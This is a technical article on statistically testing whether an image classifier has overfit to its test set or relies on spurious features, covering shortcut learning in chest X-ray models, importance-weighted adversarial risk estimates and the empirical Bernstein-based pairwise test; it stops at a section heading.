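# Detecting whether a classifier has overfit to noise or spurious features with adversarial examples and statistical tests

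## Fitted noise, reused test sets and spurious features

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Given a chest X-ray, it might return "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers fit the function to examples whose labels they know, then judge it by how often it errs on other labelled examples. A low error rate can mislead for two reasons. The classifier may have fitted accidental details of particular examples, in which case it will do worse on fresh ones. Or it may rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer throughout the available data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. Researchers have devised statistical tests for both problems. In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) proposed a test for the first problem that needs only the classifier and the data on which its developers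 evaluated it.

### Risk, error rates and hypothesis tests

Write f for the classifier, X for a random input and Y for its correct label. Inputs come from some probability distribution, the data distribution, and the *risk* of f is the probability that it errs on a fresh example from that distribution:

R(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y).

Nobody has the whole distribution of chest X-rays, so developers must estimate the risk. They usually split their examples at random into a training set, which they use to fit the classifier's parameters, and a test set S, which they hold back. The training error is the fraction of training examples that f misclassifies, and the test error is the fraction of examples in S that it misclassifies.

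If the classifier f and the test set S are statistically independent, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the risk R(f), meaning that its average over many possible test sets equals the risk. The error on a single test set still varies, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 test images and a risk of 20%. If f depends on S, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, and the test error may be well below the risk.

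The *independence hypothesis* is the claim that the model and the sample are independent. It is the null hypothesis in the test of Werpachowski and colleagues, so an analyst keeps it unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The p-value measures that evidence. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true, so a lower p-value is stronger evidence. An analyst who rejects whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will reject a true null hypothesis, a mistake called a false rejection, at most 5% of the time. *Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. A high p-value from a test with little power is poor evidence of independence, since the test would probably have produced a high p-value even if the model and the sample were dependent.

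An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although its true label has not changed. The alteration can be tiny. When Werpachowski and colleagues shifted a photograph of a weighing machine by five pixels in each direction, VGG16, an image classifier from 2015, labelled it a toaster.

### One X-ray classifier, three faults

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from the first two and used the Indiana images as an external test. A classifier of this kind can go wrong in three largely unrelated ways, all of which inflate its score.

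Suppose first that the network has memorised individual training images, for example by linking a diagnosis to one patient's crooked rib or to a scratch on another image. This is *overfitting to noise*, which means fitting accidental details that do not recur in fresh data from the same distribution. Networks have ample capacity to do this. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained image classifiers directly on test data as a sanity check, and every architecture reached exactly 100% accuracy on those images. The memorised details are absent in new patients, so an untouched test set reveals the overfitting. Zech and colleagues guarded against it by ending training once performance on a separate set of tuning images stopped improving. They also assigned each NIH and Mount Sinai patient to only one of the sets. Otherwise, a second X-ray of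 a memorised patient could appear in the test set and be mistaken for a fresh case.

Now suppose that the developers train thirty versions of the network with different settings, score them all on the test set and publish the best. They didn't train on any test images, but the published model still depends on the test set because they used its scores to choose the model. This is *test-set overfitting*. In an artificial case where all thirty versions have a risk of 20% and their scores on 1,000 test images vary independently, the lowest test error will average between 17 and 18%, purely by chance, even though the version that achieves it is no better than the others.

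Real versions of a network tend to misclassify the same images, so choosing the version with the best test score gains less from luck. Fregonara and colleagues measured the remaining gain by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with thirty candidate settings in each run. They picked one setting by its test score and another by its score on separate validation data, then compared the test accuracy of the two. Choosing on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark. But on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, both methods led to the same accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same setting. In 20 of 24 pairings of architecture and benchmark, the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. These results cover only a single round of thirty trials, so they can't rule out overfitting on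 a benchmark where many groups have published for years while seeing one another's scores.

A network can also rely on a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the data at hand but is no part of what makes the label correct, and may stop predicting it elsewhere. This reliance is called *shortcut learning*. For example, radiology technicians place a metal token on the patient, in the corner of the image field, and the token often looks different from one hospital to another. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so a network that uses the token to tell the hospitals apart can predict pneumonia better than chance without using any information from the lungs.

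Zech and colleagues measured how much knowing the hospital helped to predict pneumonia. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia receives a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without the images, gave 0.861 on the pooled data. The network they trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same pool. Its AUC was lower when the hospital no longer varied: 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 in Indiana.

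They then resampled the data to isolate the cause. With pneumonia prevalence set to 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, a newly trained network scored 0.739 on the pooled data and 0.732 on the Indiana data. With prevalence set to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

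The heat maps that highlighted the token came from a second network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, and most regions of the image were enough for that on their own. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, obtained more direct evidence about a diagnostic model. When they swapped the left/right markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays, the predicted odds of disease shifted with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

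It is easier to show that a network responds to a marker than to show that it uses the marker to make a diagnosis. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found one component of an image model that concentrated on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they disabled the corresponding component in a diagnostic classifier, 5% of its predictions changed, and images with the corner-text pattern were no more affected than the rest. They infer that other components carry the same signal, but the result is equally consistent with the classifier never using the text in its diagnoses.

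### A definition by conditional independence

There is no single agreed definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. A compact one comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part and require two things of the label y:

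- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core);
- in deployment, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core).

During training, the spurious part therefore adds information about the label beyond what the core part supplies, but it adds none in deployment. Shortcut learning means relying on the spurious part.

In the X-ray example, the core part is the appearance of the lungs and the spurious part is the token. If two images, one from each hospital, show identical lungs, and pneumonia looks the same in both places, the difference in prevalence alone makes the odds of pneumonia about 43 times higher for the Mount Sinai patient. In a new hospital where every image has the same token, the token cannot distinguish between patients, so the second condition holds.

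Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on where the classifier is used. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, explain that whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the deployment settings under consideration, and that deciding this takes expert knowledge of what causes what. They also separate shortcuts from features with no real connection to COVID-19, such as the number of ribs. Rib count may happen to correlate with the disease in a small sample, but the association fades as data accumulate. A hospital watermark, by contrast, keeps predicting the disease however many X-rays arrive from the same hospitals. More data from the same source therefore reduces fitted noise but does not remove a shortcut.

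The definition excludes some features that still cause problems. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex and position in X-rays from new hospitals too. If those traits also correlate with the disease there, the second condition fails and they do not count as spurious, even though the model is still using something other than pathology. Chest drains raise a similar problem. They treat a collapsed lung, so they appear in X-rays of patients whose diagnosis is already known. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network tested by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Whether the drain counts as spurious depends on whether the model is deployed on the ward or in the emergency room, where no one has inserted a drain yet.

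### Dependence on a sample and reliance on a feature

What a classifier memorises depends on the particular training sample, and the version chosen by tuning on test scores depends on the particular test sample. If the developers had drawn a different sample from the same hospitals, the network would have memorised different scratches, or a different version would have scored well by luck. Reliance on the token does not depend on the sample in this way, because a second sample from the same two hospitals would show the same tokens with the same differences in prevalence and would produce much the same network.

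Suppose that a training procedure produces f using only the training set and some random numbers, and that the test set S is an independent sample from the same pool of hospitals. Then S and f are independent, whatever features f uses, so the test error is an unbiased estimate of R(f). R(f) really is low on that pool, because the token is informative there. The mistake is to assume that the classifier will be used on that same pool.

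A test of independence therefore cannot by itself find such a shortcut. The independence hypothesis is true for a network that reads tokens, just as it is for one that looks only at lungs, so a valid test rejects it no more often than its false rejection rate allows. The two faults can occur together. If the developers kept a token-reading version because it did best on the test set, the test may reject the hypothesis, but because of that selection, not because the network reads tokens. Running the test on the training set would not solve this, since any model fitted to a training set depends on it, whether or not the model is sound.

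Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. They say that overfitting features fail even on test data from the training distribution, whereas shortcut features work on that data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. An ordinary test set therefore cannot show whether a model has learned the shortcut or the intended rule. Muhumuza and Kalenzi make a similar point about X-ray models evaluated on held-out images from a single institution.

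### Why the usual figures do not reveal test-set overfitting

For test-set overfitting, the right thing to test is whether the classifier is independent of the test set, but the figures developers normally have do not test this. A test error of 17% may belong to a classifier with a risk of 17%, or to one with a risk of 20% that someone selected because it happened to do well on that test set.

Generalisation bounds are theorems that limit, with a stated probability, how far the risk can exceed the error on a sample. Some hold even when the classifier depends on the sample, because they allow for every classifier the procedure might have returned. For one classifier fixed in advance and 1,000 test images, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. For the best of a million candidates, the margin is 9.4 points. If the candidates are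 all possible settings of a network with seven million parameters, roughly the size of the one Zech and colleagues used, the margin far exceeds 100 points, so the bound rules out no value of the risk. Even a tight bound would only limit how much the classifier could have overfit, without showing whether it had.

A gap between training error and test error is evidence of fit to the training set. Overfitting to the test set lowers the test error, which narrows the gap and makes the model seem to generalize better than it does. Werpachowski and colleagues add that comparing confidence intervals around the two error rates has too little power to detect dependence on the test set.

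Some protocols protect a test set from repeated use, but Werpachowski and colleagues call them intrusive because everyone who consults the test set has to follow strict rules, which nobody can impose on a benchmark that has been in open use for years. The alternative is a fresh sample from the same distribution, but one is seldom available. New X-rays from Mount Sinai would come from later years, perhaps from other scanners and a different mix of patients, and any of these changes could explain a higher error on them. Newly collected test sets of photographs have the same problem.

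The adversarial test is appealing because it needs no new data and places no conditions on how the model was produced. It derives a second estimate of the model's risk from altered copies of the original test images, then tests whether that estimate differs from the test error by more than chance would explain.

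## Estimating error from adversarial examples with density-ratio weights

The error rate on altered test images depends on how hard someone tried to fool the classifier, so it is a poor measure of the risk by itself. Werpachowski and colleagues estimate the risk from it by weighting each error. An error counts for less than one if the alterations produce that image more often than the data distribution does. The method adapts importance sampling, a statistical technique that they trace to Kahn and Harris in 1951.

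### Importance sampling

Suppose ten inputs, A to J, are equally likely, and a classifier f errs only on A and B. Its risk is 0.2. An analyst who does not know the risk can estimate it by drawing inputs at random and counting the errors, but on average four in five draws will be inputs that f classifies correctly. Importance sampling means drawing from a distribution in which errors are more common, then correcting for the change.

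Write p(x) for the original probability of x and q(x) for its probability under the new distribution. Let L(x) be 1 if f errs on x and 0 otherwise. Each error at x now counts p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, so a draw from q contributes on average

Σ q(x) × L(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) × L(x) = R(f).

The q terms cancel, so the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the risk for any q that gives nonzero probability to every input on which f can err. For continuous inputs, p and q are densities and an integral replaces the sum.

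The choice of q does affect the variance. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) explains that the best q is proportional to L(x) × p(x), so it never draws an input that f gets right. In the example, it would draw A and B with probability 0.5 each. The weight would be 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so a single draw would give the risk exactly, with zero variance. But the analyst would need to know the risk to calculate that weight.

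Owen therefore treats the best q as a guide for choosing a practical one. LLorente and Martino (2025) point out in *Optimality in importance sampling* that sampling from a reasonable approximation to the best q can still be more accurate than sampling from the original distribution. As an example, *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) estimates the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is about 3 in 100,000. Importance sampling gave an accurate estimate with 10,000 draws, while ordinary sampling needed about a million.

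Other researchers have used the same idea to measure how often a system fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) proposed choosing an agent's starting conditions with a learned predictor of failure and then reweighting the failures that occurred. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applied importance sampling to language models on benchmarks where errors have become rare, and repeatedly adjusted the sampling distribution toward the cases the models got wrong. Both methods generate new test cases from whatever distribution the analyst picks. That isn't possible with a fixed set of labelled photographs, so Werpachowski and colleagues move the test points they already have.

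### Conditions on the generator

An *adversarial example generator* is a rule g that assigns to each input x an input g(x), with the aim of moving correctly classified inputs to places where f errs. Write f* for the function that gives the true label of each input. Apart from inputs with zero probability, g must satisfy two conditions, and the version for images adds a third:

- **G1:** f*(g(x)) = f*(x), so g preserves the true label.
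- **G2:** g(x) = x whenever f errs on x, so g leaves misclassified inputs in place.
- **G3:** p(g(x)) = p(x), so g moves an input only to a place with the same original density.

The generator does not have to produce a misclassified example from every input. It may leave a correctly classified input unchanged or change it to another input that f also classifies correctly.

In the ten-point example, suppose that C and D have the same true label as A, and that g moves both onto A and leaves the other eight points fixed. Then g satisfies G1 because the labels agree, G2 because A and B stay in place, and G3 because all ten points are equally likely.

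G1 allows the analyst to reuse the original labels for the altered images. Attacks are usually designed to satisfy it by moving inputs only a short distance. This works if very few inputs lie close enough to the boundary between two true classes for such a move to cross it. Those that do can bias the estimate in proportion to their probability. Werpachowski and colleagues argue that the conclusions remain valid as long as this probability is negligible compared with the error estimates. By that standard, borderline images that make up 1% of the data could matter a great deal for a classifier with a 3% error rate.

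Using f* also limits the method to noise-free labels, because f* gives each input exactly one label. If the same image could receive different labels, f* would not exist. Werpachowski and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable for image recognition and leave noisy labels to future work.

More recent evidence makes it look less safe for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and one of the two benchmarks in their study. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images had more than one correct label, and 3.8% contained no object from any ImageNet class.

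Defining f*(x) as the label the annotators would record for x, right or wrong, does not guarantee that G1 holds. The annotators would have to repeat their mistakes on a slightly altered copy of the image. They would also have to make the same choice between two correct labels, for example on a photograph that shows both a desk and a lamp.

### The perturbed distribution and its weights

If X is a random draw from the data distribution, g(X) follows the *perturbed distribution*, whose probability or density at x is p_g(x). In the example, g(X) equals A whenever X is A, C or D, so p_g(A) = 0.3. No input maps to C or D, so each has probability 0, and the other seven points keep their probability of 0.1.

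The *density ratio* is

h_g(x) = p(x)/p_g(x)

at every x where f errs. Its value elsewhere is irrelevant, because it only ever multiplies errors. The weight is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 at A and 0.1/0.1 = 1 at B.

The weights can differ from 1 even when g satisfies G3. G3 requires only that g move each input to a place with the same original density, while h_g compares the original and perturbed densities at a single point. If g moves several inputs to the same point, the perturbed density there rises, even though all of them came from places with the same original density. For example, when the data are uniformly distributed, any g that keeps inputs within the range of the data satisfies G3, however many it sends to the same point.

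G3 makes it possible to calculate the weights. Nobody knows the density of photographs, but if A, C and D have the same density, it cancels from the ratio and leaves a weight of 1/3 at A. For images that g shifts by a few pixels, the main task is to find which neighbouring images g would map to the same image.

The method requires a known weight, which rules out many stronger attacks. Reviewers of the paper by Werpachowski and colleagues at NeurIPS 2019 disagreed about how much this mattered. One thought shifting an image was a much weaker attack than the usual pixel-by-pixel changes and called the work "a bit premature" without more compelling attacks. Another replied that the altered images should remain realistic and that shifting is a good way to ensure this.

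When the analyst knows the density, G3 is unnecessary and the weight can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Werpachowski and colleagues built an artificial problem of this kind, with points in 500 dimensions whose true label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. Their generator shifts each correctly classified point a fixed distance toward the wrong side of f's decision boundary, the surface where f's answer changes, unless the shift would change the true label. If x lands on a misclassified point x′, the density there becomes the sum of the two original densities, so

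h_g(x′) = p(x′)/(p(x′) + p(x)).

A point that lands where the data are half as dense as where it started receives a weight of 1/3. The artificial data also have a narrow empty gap between the two classes, and a point that lands in the gap receives a weight of zero. Errors of f on inputs that never occur in the data therefore add nothing to the estimate, however many an attack finds.

### Bias and variance

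For a test set of m inputs X₁, …, X_m, the *adversarial risk estimate* is

(1/m) Σ L(g(X_i)) × h_g(g(X_i)).

In words, the analyst applies g to each test input, checks whether f errs on the result, and averages the weights of the errors.

The weights can never exceed 1. To see this, take any set K of inputs on which f errs. If X is in K, then g(X) is in K too, because G2 leaves X in place. Some correctly classified inputs may also move into K, but none can leave, so

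P(g(X) ∈ K) ≥ P(X ∈ K).

Since this holds for every such set, p_g(x) ≥ p(x) and h_g(x) ≤ 1 wherever f errs. The perturbed distribution therefore has positive density at every misclassified point where the original distribution does, as importance sampling requires.

Importance sampling in general has no such limit on its weights. Where q is much smaller than p, an error can receive a huge weight, and a few draws can dominate the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* bounds its weights by mixing some of the original distribution into the sampling distribution. G2 has much the same effect because it keeps the original errors in place.

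Now suppose that f and the test set are independent, and that g depends on f but not on the particular test inputs. Each X_i is then an ordinary draw from p, and g(X_i) is an ordinary draw from p_g. The average contribution of one input is

E[L(g(X)) × h_g(g(X))] = Σ p_g(x) × L(x) × p(x)/p_g(x) = Σ p(x) × L(x) = R(f).

The adversarial risk estimate is therefore unbiased. Like the test error, it may be biased if f depends on the test set. It may also be biased if the analyst tries several generators on the test set and keeps the one with the most interesting result.

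Werpachowski and colleagues used the artificial problem to check whether the weighted estimate is unbiased. They trained a linear classifier on 500 points, tested it on 10,000 independent ones and varied the length of the shift from 0.01 to 100. The unweighted adversarial error rate changed a great deal over this range, but the weighted estimate stayed essentially constant.

For the variance, note that L is always 0 or 1 and h_g is between 0 and 1 wherever f errs. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 cannot make it larger, so the mean square of L × h_g is at most its mean, which is R(f). The variance of the estimate is 1/m times the mean square minus R(f)², which gives

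variance of the adversarial risk estimate ≤ (R(f) − R(f)²)/m = variance of the test error.

In the ten-point example, a draw contributes 1/3 if it is A, C or D, 1 if it is B, and 0 otherwise. The unweighted adversarial error is 0.4, twice the risk, while the weighted average is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. The variance per draw is 0.3 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.2², or about 0.093, compared with 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.16 for the test error. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage points for the weighted average and about 1.3 for the test error.

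A more successful generator usually reduces the variance further, because more of the sampled points are errors and each has a lower weight. Suppose that A and B have different labels and each shares its label with four of the other eight points. If g moved each of those eight points onto whichever of A or B shares its label, both weights would be 1/5 and every draw would contribute exactly 0.2. This is the best possible sampling distribution, but calculating the weights would again require knowing what share of all inputs ends up at each error. Restricting g to short moves avoids this problem, because only nearby inputs can then land on a given point.

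### When the classifier depends on the sample

If a test set contains C, D and three other correctly classified points that g does not change, the test error is 0. But g moves C and D onto A, where f errs, and each of these errors has a weight of 1/3. The adversarial risk estimate is therefore (1/3 + 1/3)/5, or about 0.13. It includes the error at A even though A is not in the test set.

This gap alone is not evidence that f depends on the sample, because five independent draws will miss both A and B about 33% of the time. Other samples can produce a gap in the opposite direction. Each C or D in the sample adds 1/3 to the weighted total and nothing to the error count. Each A adds 1/3 to the weighted total and 1 to the error count, a difference of 2/3 in the opposite direction. Independent draws produce C or D twice as often as A, so the differences cancel on average. If the developers chose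 f because it made few errors on the sample, the sample will tend to contain too few points like A for the differences to cancel, and the weighted estimate should be higher than the test error.

The weighted estimate may be lower than the true risk. We can imitate this kind of selection by drawing many samples of five points and keeping only those with a test error of 0. The weighted estimate averages about 0.083 in the remaining samples, well below the true risk of 0.2.

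Werpachowski and colleagues found the same ordering in a second version of their artificial problem. They trained a linear classifier on half of its own test set of 1,000 points and heavily penalized it for using the one coordinate that determines the label. Its true risk was about 0.5. The weighted estimate was at least as high as the test error, but both were below the true risk. A gap between the two estimates can therefore indicate overfitting, but the weighted estimate is not a corrected error rate that developers could report instead of the test error.

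They give three reasons to expect overfitting to affect the weighted estimate less than the test error. First, the estimate depends partly on inputs that the training procedure did not use, like A in the example. Second, the generator searches for errors, which counteracts the artificially low number of errors in the sample. Third, when inputs have many dimensions, an overfitted classifier may misclassify points very close to its decision boundary, where a carefully designed generator can find them.

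These reasons are heuristic and don't prove anything about the test's power. The second is also weaker than it seems, because the generator raises the unweighted error of a sound classifier too, and the weights are meant to cancel that increase. The proofs of unbiasedness and lower variance apply only when f and the sample are independent, so they don't establish how far apart the two estimates will be when f depends on the sample.

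Conditions G1 to G3 alone also cannot guarantee any power. The rule g(x) = x satisfies all three. Every weight is then 1, so the two estimates are identical on every test set, no matter how badly the classifier has overfit to it.

The length of the shift matters for a similar reason. In the artificial problem, a very short shift moves hardly any points across the classifier's decision boundary and leaves nearly all the weights close to 1. A very long shift produces many new errors, but in regions where data almost never occur, so their weights are close to 0. In both cases, the weighted estimate almost equals the test error, even for the classifier that trained on its own test set. To detect the overfitting, the generator has to move points far enough to produce new errors while keeping them where real data are reasonably common.

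## The test for one trained model

The test compares the two estimates of the risk on the same test set:

T = adversarial risk estimate − test error.

If the classifier f and the test set are independent, each estimate equals R(f) on average, so T is zero on average. Werpachowski and colleagues reject independence when T is further from zero than chance would plausibly explain. To set that threshold, they write T as an average with one term per test input.

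### What each input contributes

For m test inputs, T = (1/m) Σ T_i, where

T_i = L(g(X_i)) × h_g(g(X_i)) − L(X_i).

As before, L is 1 where f errs and 0 elsewhere, g is the generator and h_g is the density ratio. The value of T_i depends on what happened to the input:

- If f classifies X_i correctly and g moves it to a point where f errs, T_i is the weight h_g at the new point, which is at least 0.
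- If f already misclassifies X_i, g leaves it in place and T_i = h_g(X_i) − 1, which is at most 0.
- If f classifies both X_i and g(X_i) correctly, T_i = 0.

Under independence, the positive and negative terms cancel on average at every error of f separately. Take a point x where f errs. A share p(x) of all inputs start there, and each contributes h_g(x) − 1. A further share p_g(x) − p(x) arrive from elsewhere, and each contributes h_g(x). Since p_g(x) = p(x)/h_g(x), the total is

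p(x) × (h_g(x) − 1) + (p(x)/h_g(x) − p(x)) × h_g(x) = 0.

A sample that f has memorised contains too few errors, so it lacks some of the negative terms and T tends to be positive. The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the fitting changes only the number of errors in the sample. Let R be the risk, e the test error, and h̄ the average weight at the points that f misclassifies in the original distribution. A misclassified input contributes h̄ − 1 on average. For the terms to cancel under independence, a correctly classified input must contribute R(1 − h̄)/(1 − R) on average. In a sample with test error e, the average of T is therefore

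(1 − h̄) × (R − e)/(1 − R).

In the ten-point example, R is 0.2 and h̄ is 2/3, which gives 0.083 for samples without errors, as before.

The test uses the absolute value of T, so it can also reject when T is far below zero. That would mean the sample contains surprisingly many of f's errors, the opposite of what fitting to the sample normally produces. It could also mean that the generator has violated one of its conditions. An analyst should therefore report the sign of T along with the p-value.

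### The basic test and the pairwise test

Both versions of the test rely on the empirical Bernstein bound, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true mean. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, used it to decide when an algorithm had drawn enough samples. For m independent draws from the same distribution, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

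|sample average − true mean| ≤ σ √(2 ln(3/δ)/m) + 3U ln(3/δ)/m.

σ is the standard deviation observed in the sample, and U is the range, the largest possible value minus the smallest. The bound holds for any sample size and does not require knowing the true variance. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for any sample size, but its width depends on the range and not on the standard deviation. Mnih and colleagues explain that the empirical Bernstein bound is much tighter when the standard deviation is small compared with the range, because the term containing U shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

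The basic test applies the bound twice, to get one confidence interval around the test error and another around the adversarial risk estimate. For a test at the 5% level, each is a 97.5% interval. Under independence, each interval misses R(f) with probability at most 2.5%, so both contain it, and therefore overlap, with probability at least 95%. If the intervals do not overlap, the analyst rejects the independence hypothesis.

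The pairwise test applies the bound once, to the differences T_i. Their true mean is zero under independence, so the analyst rejects at level δ if

|T| > σ √(2 ln(3/δ)/m) + 3U ln(3/δ)/m,

where σ is now the standard deviation of the T_i.

Suppose, as an invented example, that f has a risk of 25%, h̄ is 0.75 and the test set has 50,000 images. The standard deviation is about 0.433 for the individual errors and 0.354 for the weighted adversarial errors. At the 5% level, the intervals in the basic test extend 0.63 and 0.52 percentage points on either side of the estimates, so it rejects only if the estimates differ by more than 1.15 points. The differences T_i have a standard deviation of only 0.25. With U = 1.5, the pairwise test rejects once T exceeds 0.36 points, less than a third of the basic test's threshold.

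The pairwise test improves on the basic test mostly because the two estimates are correlated. If a test set happens to contain many images that f gets wrong, both estimates rise, and taking their difference removes much of this shared variation. The basic test instead counts this variation as uncertainty in each estimate. The pairwise test also needs only one bound at level δ, whereas the basic test needs two stricter bounds and adds their widths.

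The amount that cancels follows from the definitions. The product of the ordinary and weighted errors is nonzero only when f misclassifies the original input, and it then equals h_g(X). The average of this product equals the average square of the weighted error, so the covariance of the two errors is the variance of the weighted one. Hence

variance of T_i = variance of the ordinary error − variance of the weighted error = R(1 − h̄).

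In the example, this is 0.1875 − 0.125 = 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25. If the two estimates came from separate samples of the same size, their variances would add instead, and the standard deviation would be 0.56.

Pairing also suits the empirical Bernstein bound. Individual errors are always 0 or 1, so they have the largest variance possible for their mean and range. Many of the T_i are 0 and the rest are usually fractions, so their variance is small compared with their range. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance, and would set the threshold in the example at 0.91 points instead of 0.36.

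Werpachowski and colleagues point out that the test requires both a small variance and two estimates that behave differently when f depends on the sample, which calls for a strong attack. When fitting changes only the number of errors, the formulas above show that the expected T is proportional to 1 − h̄ and its standard deviation to √(1 − h̄). An attack that lowers the weights therefore makes T noisier, but it increases the expected T by a larger factor.

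### The p-value formula

The p-value is the smallest δ at which the pairwise test rejects. To find it, set |T| equal to the threshold and write s for √(ln(3/δ)/m). The result is a quadratic equation in s:

3U s² + √2 σ s − |T| = 0.

Taking the positive root, squaring it and solving for δ gives

p = min{1, 3 exp[−(m/(9U²)) × (σ² + 3U|T| − σ √(σ² + 6U|T|))]}.

The analyst needs only the number of inputs, the observed T, the standard deviation of the T_i and their range U. Each T_i lies between −1 and 1, so U = 2 is always valid. The range can be smaller if a deterministic generator moves inputs only between points with the same original density. The density at any new error is then at least twice as high after the perturbation, because the point's original density is added to the equal density of the input that moved there. The error's weight is therefore at most 1/2, so each T_i lies between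 −1 and 1/2 and U = 1.5.

The next table uses U = 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the example. The last column replaces the bound with the usual normal approximation, found by dividing T by its standard error, σ/√m, and looking up the result in a two-sided normal table.

| T | Test inputs | p-value from the bound | p-value from the normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50,000 | 0.0017 | 0.000008 |
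| 0.002 | 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.074 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.046 |
| 0.002 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.42 |

With 50,000 images, a gap of 0.5 percentage points is strong evidence against independence, but a gap of 0.2 points is almost no evidence. With 10,000 images, even a gap of 0.5 points gives a p-value of 0.67.

In the last row, the exponential part of the formula gives 2.26, which the formula caps at 1. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) notes that values above one are uninteresting and can safely be truncated. A value above one only means that T is too small for the bound to rule out chance at any level.

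Werpachowski and colleagues often state their results as confidence levels, which are 1 minus the p-value. A p-value of 0.74 is a rejection "at a confidence level of 26%". This means that the test would reject only if the analyst accepted a false rejection rate of 74%, not that there is a 26% probability that f depends on the test set.

### Why the p-values pile up near 1

A p-value is valid if small values occur no more often under the null hypothesis than they would in a uniform draw between 0 and 1 (*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, 2026). It doesn't have to be uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis, although it is in many textbook tests. The pairwise test's p-value is valid because it is at most u only when |T| reaches the threshold for level u, and the bound limits the probability of that to u.

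In practice the probability is far below u. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour in confidence intervals. Most of the methods it studies are designed to produce intervals that contain the true value exactly 95% of the time. Intervals from concentration inequalities, such as the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds, are guaranteed to contain it at least 95% of the time and may do so more often.

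In the example with 50,000 images, the formula gives p = 1 whenever |T| is below about 0.0018, or 1.57 standard errors. If f is independent of the test set, T is close to normally distributed, so this happens about 88% of the time. Rejection at the 5% level requires |T| to be at least 3.2 standard errors, which happens by chance in about one in 700 tests instead of one in 20. A histogram of p-values from models independent of the test set should therefore have a tall spike at 1 and a thin tail toward 0.

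The extra protection against false rejections reduces the test's power. Suppose f depends on the test set so that T averages 0.0036. With 50,000 images, the test would reject at the 5% level about half the time. A test based on the normal approximation would need about 19,000 images for the same power. But that approximation has no guarantee for a finite sample, and it can be poor when the sample is small or only a few of the T_i differ from zero.

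More recent bounds recover part of the lost power. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) compares several with the ordinary Bernstein bound, which requires knowing the true variance. In large samples, one widely used version from 2009 gives one-sided 95% intervals about 11% longer than the ordinary bound does. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derived an interval that avoids this penalty in large samples. It is the only closed-form interval known to do so, according to *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces* (2024).

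The interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas would improve the pairwise test only modestly. In large samples, it would lower the 5% threshold from about 2.9 standard errors to 2.7, compared with 1.96 for the normal approximation. In the second row of the table, its leading term would lower the p-value from 0.74 to about 0.40. Most of the gap between 0.74 and the normal approximation's 0.074 thus comes from requiring a guarantee for every bounded distribution, and little comes from estimating the variance.

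### A synthetic problem with known weights

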